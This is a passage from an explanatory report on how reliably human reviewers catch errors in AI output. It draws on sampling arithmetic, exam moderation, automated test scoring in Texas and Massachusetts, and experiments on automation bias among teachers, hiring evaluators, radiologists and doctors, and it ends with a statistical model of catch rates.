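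Some boards also let a moderator ignore one script per sample as an outlier. If a school has marked one in ten scripts badly wrong, a moderator who looks at five has only a 41% chance of finding at least one error, even if she recognises every error she sees. If she may ignore one outlier, she needs to find at least two, and the chance falls to 8%. But if the school is so generous that 60% of its marks are outside tolerance, her chance of finding at least two is still 91%. The outlier rule makes sense for moderation, which aims to bring schools' standards into line, but it would be a poor rule for finding occasional serious mistakes.

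### How many items to check

The chance that a sample reveals a problem can be calculated from the error rate p, the checker's catch rate s and the number of items n. If she picks an item at random, the probability that it is wrong and that she catches the error is p × s. The probability that this doesn't happen for any of n items is (1 − ps)<sup>n</sup>, so

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − ps)<sup>n</sup>

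The table shows how many items she must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Error rate | Perfect checker | Checker who catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

If 1% of outputs contain an error, a checker who catches every error needs a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, while a checker who catches 40% of errors needs about 750. The total number of outputs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 is enough for the first checker whether the AI produces 10,000 letters or ten million.

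The 95% is the chance of finding at least one error, not the share of errors found. If 100 of 10,000 letters are wrong, a random sample of 299 will contain about three of them, and the rest will go out. If those three are wrong because the AI used last year's fee table, the organisation can correct the table and reissue every letter that quoted a fee. If the errors are unrelated, it can correct only the three letters it found.

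Even a large check can miss errors in the tests it leaves out. In 2006, the College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test in the United States, had already admitted giving 4,000 students wrong scores when it learned that its contractor had left 27,000 of 495,000 tests out of the recheck. Checking those tests revealed another 375 students whose scores were too low (Honawar, 2006, *Education A National Roundup*).

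Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence of a low error rate if the checker misses some errors. If a checker who catches every error finds none in 299 items, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If she catches only 40% of errors, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2.5%. An organisation that doesn't know her catch rate can't calculate this upper limit.

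A checker who wrongly flags 5% of correct items would raise about 15 false alarms in a sample of 299, compared with at most about three correct detections. Someone would have to decide which flagged items were actually wrong before the organisation could estimate its error rate.

### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

A random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, so it can reveal problems that nobody expected. But it may include few items of an uncommon kind. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 letters are in Welsh, and the AI gets 60 of those (30%) wrong but makes no other mistakes. A random sample of 300 would contain about six Welsh letters, and there is a 16% chance that it would miss all 60 wrong ones.

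To take a stratified sample, the checker divides the work into groups and draws from each. If she takes 30 Welsh letters and 270 others, she is almost certain to find the problem. She would find about nine errors in her 300 letters, or 3%, although only 0.6% of all the letters are wrong. She therefore has to allow for the size of each group when estimating the overall error rate. The moderation sample is stratified by mark. Without strong projects in it, the moderator in the earlier example could not have discovered that the school marked them too generously.

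A risk-based sample concentrates on the items that seem most likely to be wrong. Texas uses one alongside a random sample in its state school tests (STAAR). Since December 2023, a computer program has given most written answers their first score. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the program is trained to imitate human scorers and estimates how likely each of its scores is to match a human's. People then score at least a quarter of the answers, and their scores replace the program's.

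The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. People scored 28.2% of them without seeing the program's scores. The agency chose about a tenth of all answers at random for human scoring. Most of the other answers people scored were ones where the program had low confidence.

| Short answers, average exact agreement | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
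|---|---|---|
| Program and human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Two human scorers | 84.8% | 78.9% |

The program's score differed from the human score about twice as often in the low-confidence sample as in the random sample. Some of the low-confidence answers were harder to score, since people also disagreed with each other more often on them. But in the random sample the program matched the human score slightly more often than two people matched each other, and in the low-confidence sample it matched less often than they did. The confidence estimate therefore seems to identify answers that the program scores badly.

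Even so, the low-confidence rule probably missed most of the disagreements. Based on the random sample, the program and a human scorer would disagree on about 129 of every 1,000 short answers. The rule picks out roughly 180 of the 1,000, including about 50 of the disagreements. The other 80 or so are among answers where the program's confidence was higher. An organisation that relied only on a risk-based sample would never see them, and it could not tell if the confidence estimates stopped working.

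### The teacher-assessed grades of 2021

In 2021, with exams cancelled, teachers in England decided their students' GCSE and A-level grades. Exam boards then checked the evidence from 1,101 schools and colleges, about one in five, choosing some at random and targeting others. Booth reports in *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews* that 179 grades went down and 16 went up, at 26 of the schools and colleges. These changes affected 0.003% of all grades.

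The 5.7 million grades include every grade from the four schools in five that the boards did not check, so we cannot conclude that 99.997% of the grades were right. If the checked schools awarded about a fifth of the grades, roughly one in 6,000 of their grades changed. Even that would be an error rate only if the boards had examined every grade at those schools and recognised every wrong one. It would be better to divide the number of changed grades by the number of grades whose evidence somebody looked at.

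A small number of grades per school can easily miss scattered errors. If a school had awarded one unsupported grade in fifty and a board looked at 15 grades, a perfect checker would have a 26% chance of finding an unsupported one. With a catch rate of 40%, the chance would be 11%. (The 15 is illustrative.)

The boards also had no power to change a grade. If they thought the evidence didn't support one, they asked the school to reconsider it. They scrutinised 159 schools and colleges further, and 133 kept their original grades after staff supplied more examples. Some of those grades may have been correct, and others may have been generous but defensible.

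The national results show that such a check can do little about a general change in standards. The share of GCSE grades at 7 or above was 30%, up from 22% in 2019, and the share of A-level students with three As or better more than doubled. Removing 179 generous grades could not noticeably affect either figure. The extra high grades were not necessarily all mistakes, because students had been assessed in a different way. But if teachers everywhere had become somewhat more lenient, each school's evidence could still have looked reasonable on its own.

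Students who were unhappy with their grades could take exams that autumn. At A level, just under 40% improved their grade, about 30% got the same one and about 30% got a lower one. These students chose to sit the exams and had more time to prepare, so their results can't be used to estimate how many of the summer grades were wrong. But the results show that a separate assessment often produced a different grade, whereas checking the evidence hardly ever did.

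In nearly 98% of the schools and colleges checked, the process led to no grade changes, so the boards can't have found many cases that they thought clearly indefensible. Knowing that a check was possible may also have made teachers more careful, though the number of changes can't show whether it did.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how computers score essays in the state tests, the MCAS. In grades 3 to 8, a computer gives each essay its first score, and human scorers also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, a computer and a person both score every essay.

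In 2025, about 1,400 of some 750,000 MCAS essays got wrong scores because of what the state education department called a technical issue. The Boston.com article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) says that a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed in July that some of her students' scores did not fit their essays. A district official reread three of them. She found that the computer's scores were off by one point on one essay and two points on another, and she gave the third a 6 out of 7 where the computer had given it 0. The state was still releasing preliminary results and asking districts to report problems. Its contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays.

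The same official suggested that having people score 10% of the essays might not be enough. A 10% sample is too small to correct every wrong score, but it should have been more than large enough to reveal the fault. If the wrong scores were spread evenly, human scorers would have read about 140 of the affected essays. If they caught 40% of those errors, they would have found about 56.

The public accounts don't explain why a teacher reported the fault rather than the human scorers. The affected essays may have been hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements between the program and the scorers. In the Texas random sample, the program's score for an essay's ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, differed from the human score by two points or more in 7% to 13% of cases. At the lower rate, the 75,000 double-scored essays in Massachusetts would have produced over 5,000 such differences, and 140 more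 would barely have changed the total. Other possibilities are that the fault affected essays outside the sample or that somebody noticed the discrepancies too late.

The teacher, unlike the human scorers, knew what her students could do, so a 0 for a capable writer would have looked wrong to her at once. But only one or two students were affected in a typical district, so many teachers would have had little chance of spotting a pattern. When an organisation uses AI, its customers or front-line staff might similarly recognise errors that a central reviewer treats as ordinary differences of opinion.

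### Human rescoring in Texas

In Texas, parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reports that districts had sent in about 21,600 tests that year, and that 28% of the scores had changed by the end of July. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026, of which more than 13,300, or about 21%, led to higher scores.

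These figures are not error rates for the computer program, because schools choose which answers to challenge and rescoring can raise a score but not lower it. Ordinary disagreement between the program and human scorers would produce many increases. In the 2024 random sample, the two gave different scores for an essay's ideas about 46% of the time, though their average scores were similar. If about half of those human scores were higher, rescoring essays at random would raise roughly 23% of the scores, which is close to the overall results for 2025 and 2026.

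The program had given the original score in 58% of the 2026 increases, and people had given it in the other 42%. People's scores seem overrepresented, since people score only about a quarter of all answers. But they get many of the answers that are hardest to score, so this doesn't show that they are less accurate than the program. When districts sued over the scoring system, a Texas court said that the rescoring results could show whether the program and a person had agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

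The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. About 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across the state submitted for rescoring got a higher score. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by four points or more on a 10-point scale. The state agency said that rescoring generally changes scores because judgments of writing vary, and the districts had chosen these tests because their scores looked wrong. Still, such large and frequent increases in one grade suggest a systematic fault, which would justify checking a random sample of that grade's other tests.

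Rescoring on request helps only the students whose schools ask for it. Texas has also made a systematic correction, which can reach everyone, whether or not anyone complains. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that experts had reviewed short typed answers that did not fit the original scoring rules (a student might have typed "ferst" for "first"). The automated essay-scoring program had not scored any of these answers. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores of about 27,200 students.

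## How people check work they are told came from an AI

The people who double-scored answers in Texas did not see the computer program's scores, whereas someone who signs off AI output sees that output and knows an AI produced it. Knowing this could make her more or less careful than she would be with a colleague's work.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half of them that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had.

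The mark was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so they only had to count them before giving the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 marks away.

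| Version | Fair mark | Gap when a colleague gave the 5 | Gap when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. The averages differed by 0.20 marks, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 marks, or 22%, their headline figure. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.10 and 0.50 marks. When the mark was too lenient, teachers left slightly less of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

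The label made much less difference than the wrong mark itself. Although the teachers could have read the fair mark off the page, on average they moved only about half of the way from the wrong mark of 5 to a fair mark of 8, and less than half of the way from 5 to a fair mark of 2. Assuming they would all have given the fair mark without seeing the 5, and few of them overshot it, they retained about 54% of their disagreement with a colleague's harsh mark and 47% with an AI's. For lenient marks, the figures were about 36% and 40%. Examiners who re-marked scripts with the first mark in view retained a similar share, between a third and a half.

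However, no group of teachers marked the exercise without seeing the 5, so anchoring may not explain all of the gap. A teacher might feel that a student with one right answer out of five deserves more than 2 for effort. Some said in their comments that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. Such sympathy would raise marks, bringing them closer to the fair mark in the harsh version and further from it in the lenient one, which is the pattern in the table.

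An average gap also doesn't show what share of teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.58 could mean that 53% of the teachers kept the 5 and the others all gave an 8, which would be a catch rate of 47%. It could also mean that nearly everyone noticed the error but raised the mark only to 6 or 7. The catch rate would then be close to 100%, but hardly anyone would have corrected the error fully.

The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or felt confident with technology. In each of these groups it widened the gap by about 0.4 to 0.5 marks, while its effect on the other teachers was close to zero. An organisation might well choose younger, highly educated and technically confident people to review its AI's work. It is too early to conclude that they make worse reviewers, because the estimates for some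 of these groups overlap with those for the other teachers.

Goulas and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect was due to teachers' views of the original grader. After giving their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood the grader's reasons. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each factor separately and the ratings overlap. The researchers conclude that teachers let a strict AI mark stand when they see the AI as competent and accountable.

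There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. A teacher who had just left the 5 in place had a motive to rate the grader highly, so the ratings may be a result of the decision rather than its cause. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague on average, in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it was more competent.

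The teachers were answering a survey about a single exercise, and no student's grade depended on it. Teachers rarely have a list of which answers are right when they grade real work, so they may find errors harder to correct. Two of the researchers have since registered a plan for a larger experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026). A third of its 3,000 teachers would mark without AI, providing the comparison group this study lacked. Some of the others would get an AI assistant that the researchers had made systematically harsh.

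### Grading first and seeing the AI's grade second

A hiring trial in Ghana measured more directly how much an AI's grade influences people, because evaluators recorded their own grade before seeing the AI's. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports the trial, which was run with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators grade each from 1 to 5 against detailed criteria. A total of 18 or more earns an interview.

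The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to one of three methods. In the first, an evaluator's grades decided who was invited. In the second, an evaluator graded each essay, then saw the grade from the language model GPT-4 and could change her own. In the third, GPT-4's grades decided who was invited.

The evaluators' first grades matched GPT-4's on only 36% of essays, and GPT-4 was usually more generous. Seeing GPT-4's grade raised agreement to 47.7%. When the two grades differed, the evaluators changed theirs 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point. Their final grade still differed from GPT-4's in 81% of these cases.

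Comparing evaluators' first and final grades for the same essay gives an estimate of how much of a disagreement they kept. When an evaluator and GPT-4 disagreed, their grades were 1.4 points apart on average, and the evaluator then moved about 0.3 points towards GPT-4's grade. Evaluators therefore kept about three quarters of the disagreement, much more than the examiners or the Greek teachers did. Having to commit to a grade first probably helped. But these were different people doing a different task, and they may have trusted GPT-4 less than an examiner trusts a colleague.

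Evaluators recorded their own grade first, but that grade was not wholly independent of the AI, because they knew in advance which applications came with an AI grade and spent about 10% less time on their first reading of those essays. They then spent enough time on the AI's grades to make the whole process 13% to 17% longer than grading without help.

The evaluators were also more willing to lower a grade to match GPT-4's than to raise one. They changed 62% of the grades that were higher than GPT-4's but only 23% of those that were lower. Exam reviewers do the opposite because they find it harder to take marks away than to add them. One explanation is that the evaluators had noticed that GPT-4 graded generously, which made its low grades more informative than its high ones.

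The evaluators used their own judgement rather than rubber-stamping, but this did not lead to better hiring. The table gives the researchers' estimates of the share of all applicants who interviewed well enough to get an offer and the share who accepted one.

| Who graded the essays | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 21% | 15% |
| Evaluators who then saw GPT-4's grade | 25% | 17% |
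| GPT-4 alone | 38% | 26% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. GPT-4 did better partly because it invited more people, so fewer good candidates missed out. But among each method's 50 highest-ranked applicants, about 49% of GPT-4's got an offer, compared with 32% of the evaluators'. The interviewers did not know which method had selected a candidate.

GPT-4 was also much more consistent than the evaluators. Two evaluators who graded the same essay gave it different grades 56% of the time, whereas GPT-4's grade changed about 20% of the time when it graded an essay again. GPT-4's grades also predicted interview performance better than the evaluators' did, which matters because a marker can be consistently wrong. The best final grade would therefore have given GPT-4's grade more weight than the evaluator's, but the evaluators gave it only about a quarter of the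 weight.

The evaluators may have been pursuing a different goal from the one in the grading criteria. Applicants had used AI to write about 45% of the essays. Evaluators at first scored these essays higher than the others, by about as much as GPT-4 did, but became more sceptical of them as they read more. They also overrode GPT-4 more often on these essays than on the others. They may have seen AI use as a sign of low effort, although the criteria did not mention effort.

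### Tests with deliberately wrong AI output

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves, as exam boards do with seed items. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. As in exam marking, small errors were the hardest to catch. The experts flagged 29% of the errors that were 2 points from the right rating, 41% of those 3 points away and 55% of those 4 points away.

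The experts had their own ratings and could revise them after seeing the AI's. They did this for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct ratings. An expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own rating, so these figures don't show that the experts failed to act on errors they had noticed. The 44% therefore measures what the experts noticed, not how many wrong ratings they would have stopped in a real approval process.

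Most other tests with planted errors come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes the one with the largest effect, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard risk categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

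Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when a suggestion presented as an AI's was right, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

In a smaller experiment, wrong AI estimates had almost no overall effect on the more experienced trainee radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 20 trainees read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which junior trainees chose the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. In cancer cases, where the wrong estimate was too low, it fell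 from 92% to 48%. Among senior trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, the share hardly changed overall (90.7% and 89.3%).

The junior trainees had some doubts about the wrong estimates, giving them a typical confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, but they often followed them anyway. The senior trainees rated the wrong estimates at 1. The senior trainees may have done better than Dratsch's experts because the task was easier for someone with their training. The findings were already written out in words, and the false estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Each group had only ten trainees, so the exact figures are uncertain.

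People who have been taught about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

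This understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the first group was sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some of them may not have seen the errors, because the advice was optional and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

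In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used errors that GPT-4 had made itself. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases and varied how GPT-4 presented its advice. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, followed it in 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

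That is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Perhaps readers assume that someone has already weighed the alternatives in a list. But the percentages also come from different sets of cases, because GPT-4 made different errors in each format, with four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step version and seven wrong first choices in the lists. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate overall, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

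The table brings the results together.

| Test | Checkers | What the researchers counted | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EduPanel* | Experts on teaching | Flagged the error | 44% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Gave the right answer | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Gave the right answer | 46% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior trainees | Gave the right answer | 45% |
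| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Senior trainees | Gave the right answer | 89% |
| Trial in Pakistan | Doctors trained in using AI | Gave the right answer | About 62% (estimated) |
| Spitzer and colleagues, one diagnosis, with or without reasoning | Radiologists | Gave a different answer from the AI | 69–75% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, list of five | Radiologists | Gave a different answer from the AI's first choice | 20–37% |

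These measures are not equivalent. A doctor can reject the AI's diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so the share who gave the right answer may be lower than the share who noticed the error. A doctor who gave a different answer from the AI may also not have noticed the error, if she had already decided on her own diagnosis.

Some of the doctors would have been wrong without the AI, so it can't be blamed for all the wrong answers. Most of these experiments compare answers given after wrong advice with answers given after right advice, which exaggerates the harm if right advice also improves people's answers. At least some of the harm is real, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they had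 been without AI.

### Notes, messages and code

People who check AI output at work usually read a draft, and they may check it too lightly if it is well written. In a pilot at the New York hospital system NYU Langone, trainee doctors edited summaries of patients' hospital stays, some drafted by an AI and some by doctors. The trainees changed a smaller share of the AI's text, but the senior doctors who read the summaries afterwards found more errors in the AI-drafted ones, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review.

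Review can work much better when errors are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. When speech recognition gets a word wrong, the result often makes no sense in the sentence, and a doctor who was in the room may remember what the patient said. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to realise that something is missing.

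People also differ a lot in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 141 respondents used AI to write up their consultations. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Nearly all of the documentation was corrected by 41% of users, but 16% corrected a tenth or less. Some of the 16% may have had better software or simpler consultations, but others were probably leaving errors in. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor.

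*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies that an AI had drafted to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots of AI-drafted replies needed to edit almost every draft before sending it. These figures do not show how many errors the clinicians caught, because changing a greeting counts as an edit just as correcting a wrong dose does.

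Software developers routinely review each other's code, and now review a lot of AI-written code too. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 participants reviewed code while a device tracked their eyes. They spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not examine it more thoroughly. As in the Greek experiment, the label had only a limited effect on how people checked. Time spent looking at code does not show how many errors reviewers catch, since a reviewer can look at a faulty line for a long time without noticing the fault.

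Using a second AI to help the reviewer does not necessarily solve this problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save any time. The AI's comments redirected their attention, much as a first examiner's annotations make a second examiner more likely to notice the same things.

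### When people give an AI too little weight

Other experiments have found that experts rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Yet on average, seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses.

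The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. Their diagnoses got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although the prediction and their judgement were based largely on the same image.

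The second mistake is double counting. Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is three times as likely in those who do. The shadow raises the odds of pneumonia from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the AI then reports probable pneumonia because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned almost nothing new. But if she treats the report as separate evidence of equal strength, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

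A reviewer who agrees with an AI may therefore feel more certain than she should, especially if both have relied on the same document.

Danish doctors were sceptical of AI even when it was exactly as accurate as a familiar test. In Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), *AI adoption by human experts*, 372 primary care doctors assessed descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections before and after getting more evidence. The researchers told some doctors that this evidence was a dipstick test result and others that it was an AI's prediction. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Those who used it made the same double-counting mistake as the radiologists.

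AI assistance can also make people better at checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant that cited evidence, their accuracy rose by 6% and they needed over 25% less time per requirement. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists who worked with an AI made fewer errors overall than those who worked without it. They reported clinically significant fabrications, often mild, in 6.5% of the AI's responses. The study found that they usually identified such errors, but the 6.5% can include only the fabrications they noticed.

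Similarly, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* that students on an American economics course revised their essays better when their teaching assistants had AI suggestions. The improvement was larger when the assistants adopted more of the suggestions. Both this result and the one about court cases show that a person with an AI can outperform a person alone. That can happen even if the person misses many of the AI's errors, so neither result measures the share of errors that people catch.

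People trust AI too much in some experiments and too little in others, and much of the difference comes from how often the AI is right. When researchers plant an error, any movement towards the AI's answer counts as too much trust. Reluctance to move towards it tends to count as too little trust if the AI is better than most of the people using it. Someone who always moved halfway towards the AI's answer would therefore be judged too trusting in the first kind of experiment and not trusting enough in the second.

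Reviewers also differ widely in how much they rely on AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who look for brief awakenings in recordings of patients' sleep. By the study's measure, they typically took up about 46% of what the AI offered, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%, and some who relied on it heavily accepted awakenings that had not happened. Reviewers therefore need to be able to tell which outputs are wrong, because asking everyone to trust the AI more, or less, would help some and make others worse.

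### Where the comparison with exam marking fails

In both exam marking and AI review, people usually shift their own judgement part of the way towards the one they are checking, and they miss small errors more often than large ones. It seems reasonable to apply the findings from exam marking to AI review, but AI errors differ from examiners' errors in several ways, not all of which make the reviewer's job harder.

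Careless work by a person often has visible flaws that help a checker decide where to look. An examiner who rushed a script may have left a page without annotations, and a tired colleague's letter may contain typing errors as well as a wrong figure. An AI can state a false figure in the same polished prose as a true one, as the hospital summaries suggest, so the checker has to compare the claim with its source. Exam research offers little evidence about how persuasive writing affects a checker, because an exam mark is only a number.

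An AI also makes mistakes that a competent person rarely would. In the cardiology study, the AI assumed a patient's sex in one case and in another reported a feature of the heart scan that the records did not explicitly mention. Someone checking a colleague's summary might look for missed or misinterpreted findings, but would seldom think to check whether a finding was in the file at all. Other strange errors are easy to spot if someone looks. A reviewer would not have needed subtle judgement to question the computer's score of 0 for the Massachusetts essay that a district official gave a 6.

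AI errors are also more likely to repeat, since one system may misread the same rule in thousands of letters. How much this repetition helps a checker depends on why she misses errors. Suppose she catches 44% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and the same error comes up five times. If she has an independent 44% chance of noticing it each time, she has a 94% chance of noticing it at least once, and the organisation can then look for the other cases. But if she always notices 44% of the kinds of error and never notices the rest, seeing an error five times does not improve her chances of catching it. For example, a reviewer who does not know that a rule has changed will miss every letter that applies the old one.

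A constant bias is easier to correct in an AI than in a team of people. In the hiring trial, GPT-4's grades averaged 0.7 points higher than the evaluators'. If the organisation thought this was too generous, it could subtract the difference or raise the pass mark. A single adjustment works less well for examiners because their severity varies. It would also stop working for an AI if the supplier changed the model.

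The greatest difference from exam moderation is that the AI may be better at the task than the person checking it. Exam boards can turn to a senior examiner, but a reviewer whom the AI outperforms has no such authority to consult. She can then make the results worse even if she catches most of the AI's errors, because she may also change outputs that were correct.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and replaces every decision she disagrees with. She would get 15% of such decisions wrong herself, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She corrects 34 of the 40 errors (85%), but she also overturns 144 of the 960 correct decisions. Only about one in five of her changes is right, and the total number of errors rises from 40 to 150.

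She could still be useful if her objections led to a closer look instead of an automatic change, or if she knew something the AI did not. In the radiology experiment, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated that unless radiologists learned to combine the two sources of information correctly, it would usually be best to leave a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

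Most of the experiments with language models used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Current models are far better, so a reviewer today is more likely to be less accurate than the AI she is checking. Newer models' errors are also likely to be rarer and harder to recognise than the ones researchers planted, so the same reviewer may catch a smaller share of them than these experiments suggest.

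## An estimate of how many AI errors human sign-off catches

In the direct tests, checkers noticed or resisted from about 20% to about 90% of the AI's errors. Exam research can help explain this range because it has measured how consistent checkers are and how strongly a first mark influences them. A simple model can use those measurements to estimate a catch rate.

### A model of one checker

Suppose an AI gives 22 to an essay worth 30, so its mark is wrong by E = 8. The checker is right on average, but her blind marks have a scatter (standard deviation) of σ marks. Her blind disagreement with the AI therefore averages 8 marks and has the same scatter. She keeps a share k of that disagreement once she sees the AI's mark, and flags the mark if what remains exceeds the tolerance T. This happens when her blind disagreement is larger than T ÷ k, so

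catch rate ≈ Φ((E − T ÷ k) ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

The formula leaves out the small chance that the checker errs so far in the other direction that she flags the 22 for being too high. This second tail of the bell curve adds at most about 2 percentage points to the catch rates below. It can't be left out for a correct mark, where she is equally likely to disagree in either direction, so

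false alarm rate = 2 × Φ(−T ÷ (k × σ))

The table shows the results for a 40-mark paper with σ = 4 and T = 4.

| Error in the AI's mark | Blind checker | Keeps half of her disagreement | Keeps a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 32% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4 marks | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 8 marks | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 12 marks | 98% | 84% | 50% |

A checker who doesn't see the AI's mark catches 84% of 8-mark errors, but also flags about a third of correct marks. If she sees the AI's mark and her disagreement with it shrinks by half, she catches 50% of these errors and flags 5% of correct marks. If her disagreement shrinks to a third, she catches 16% and hardly ever flags a correct mark.

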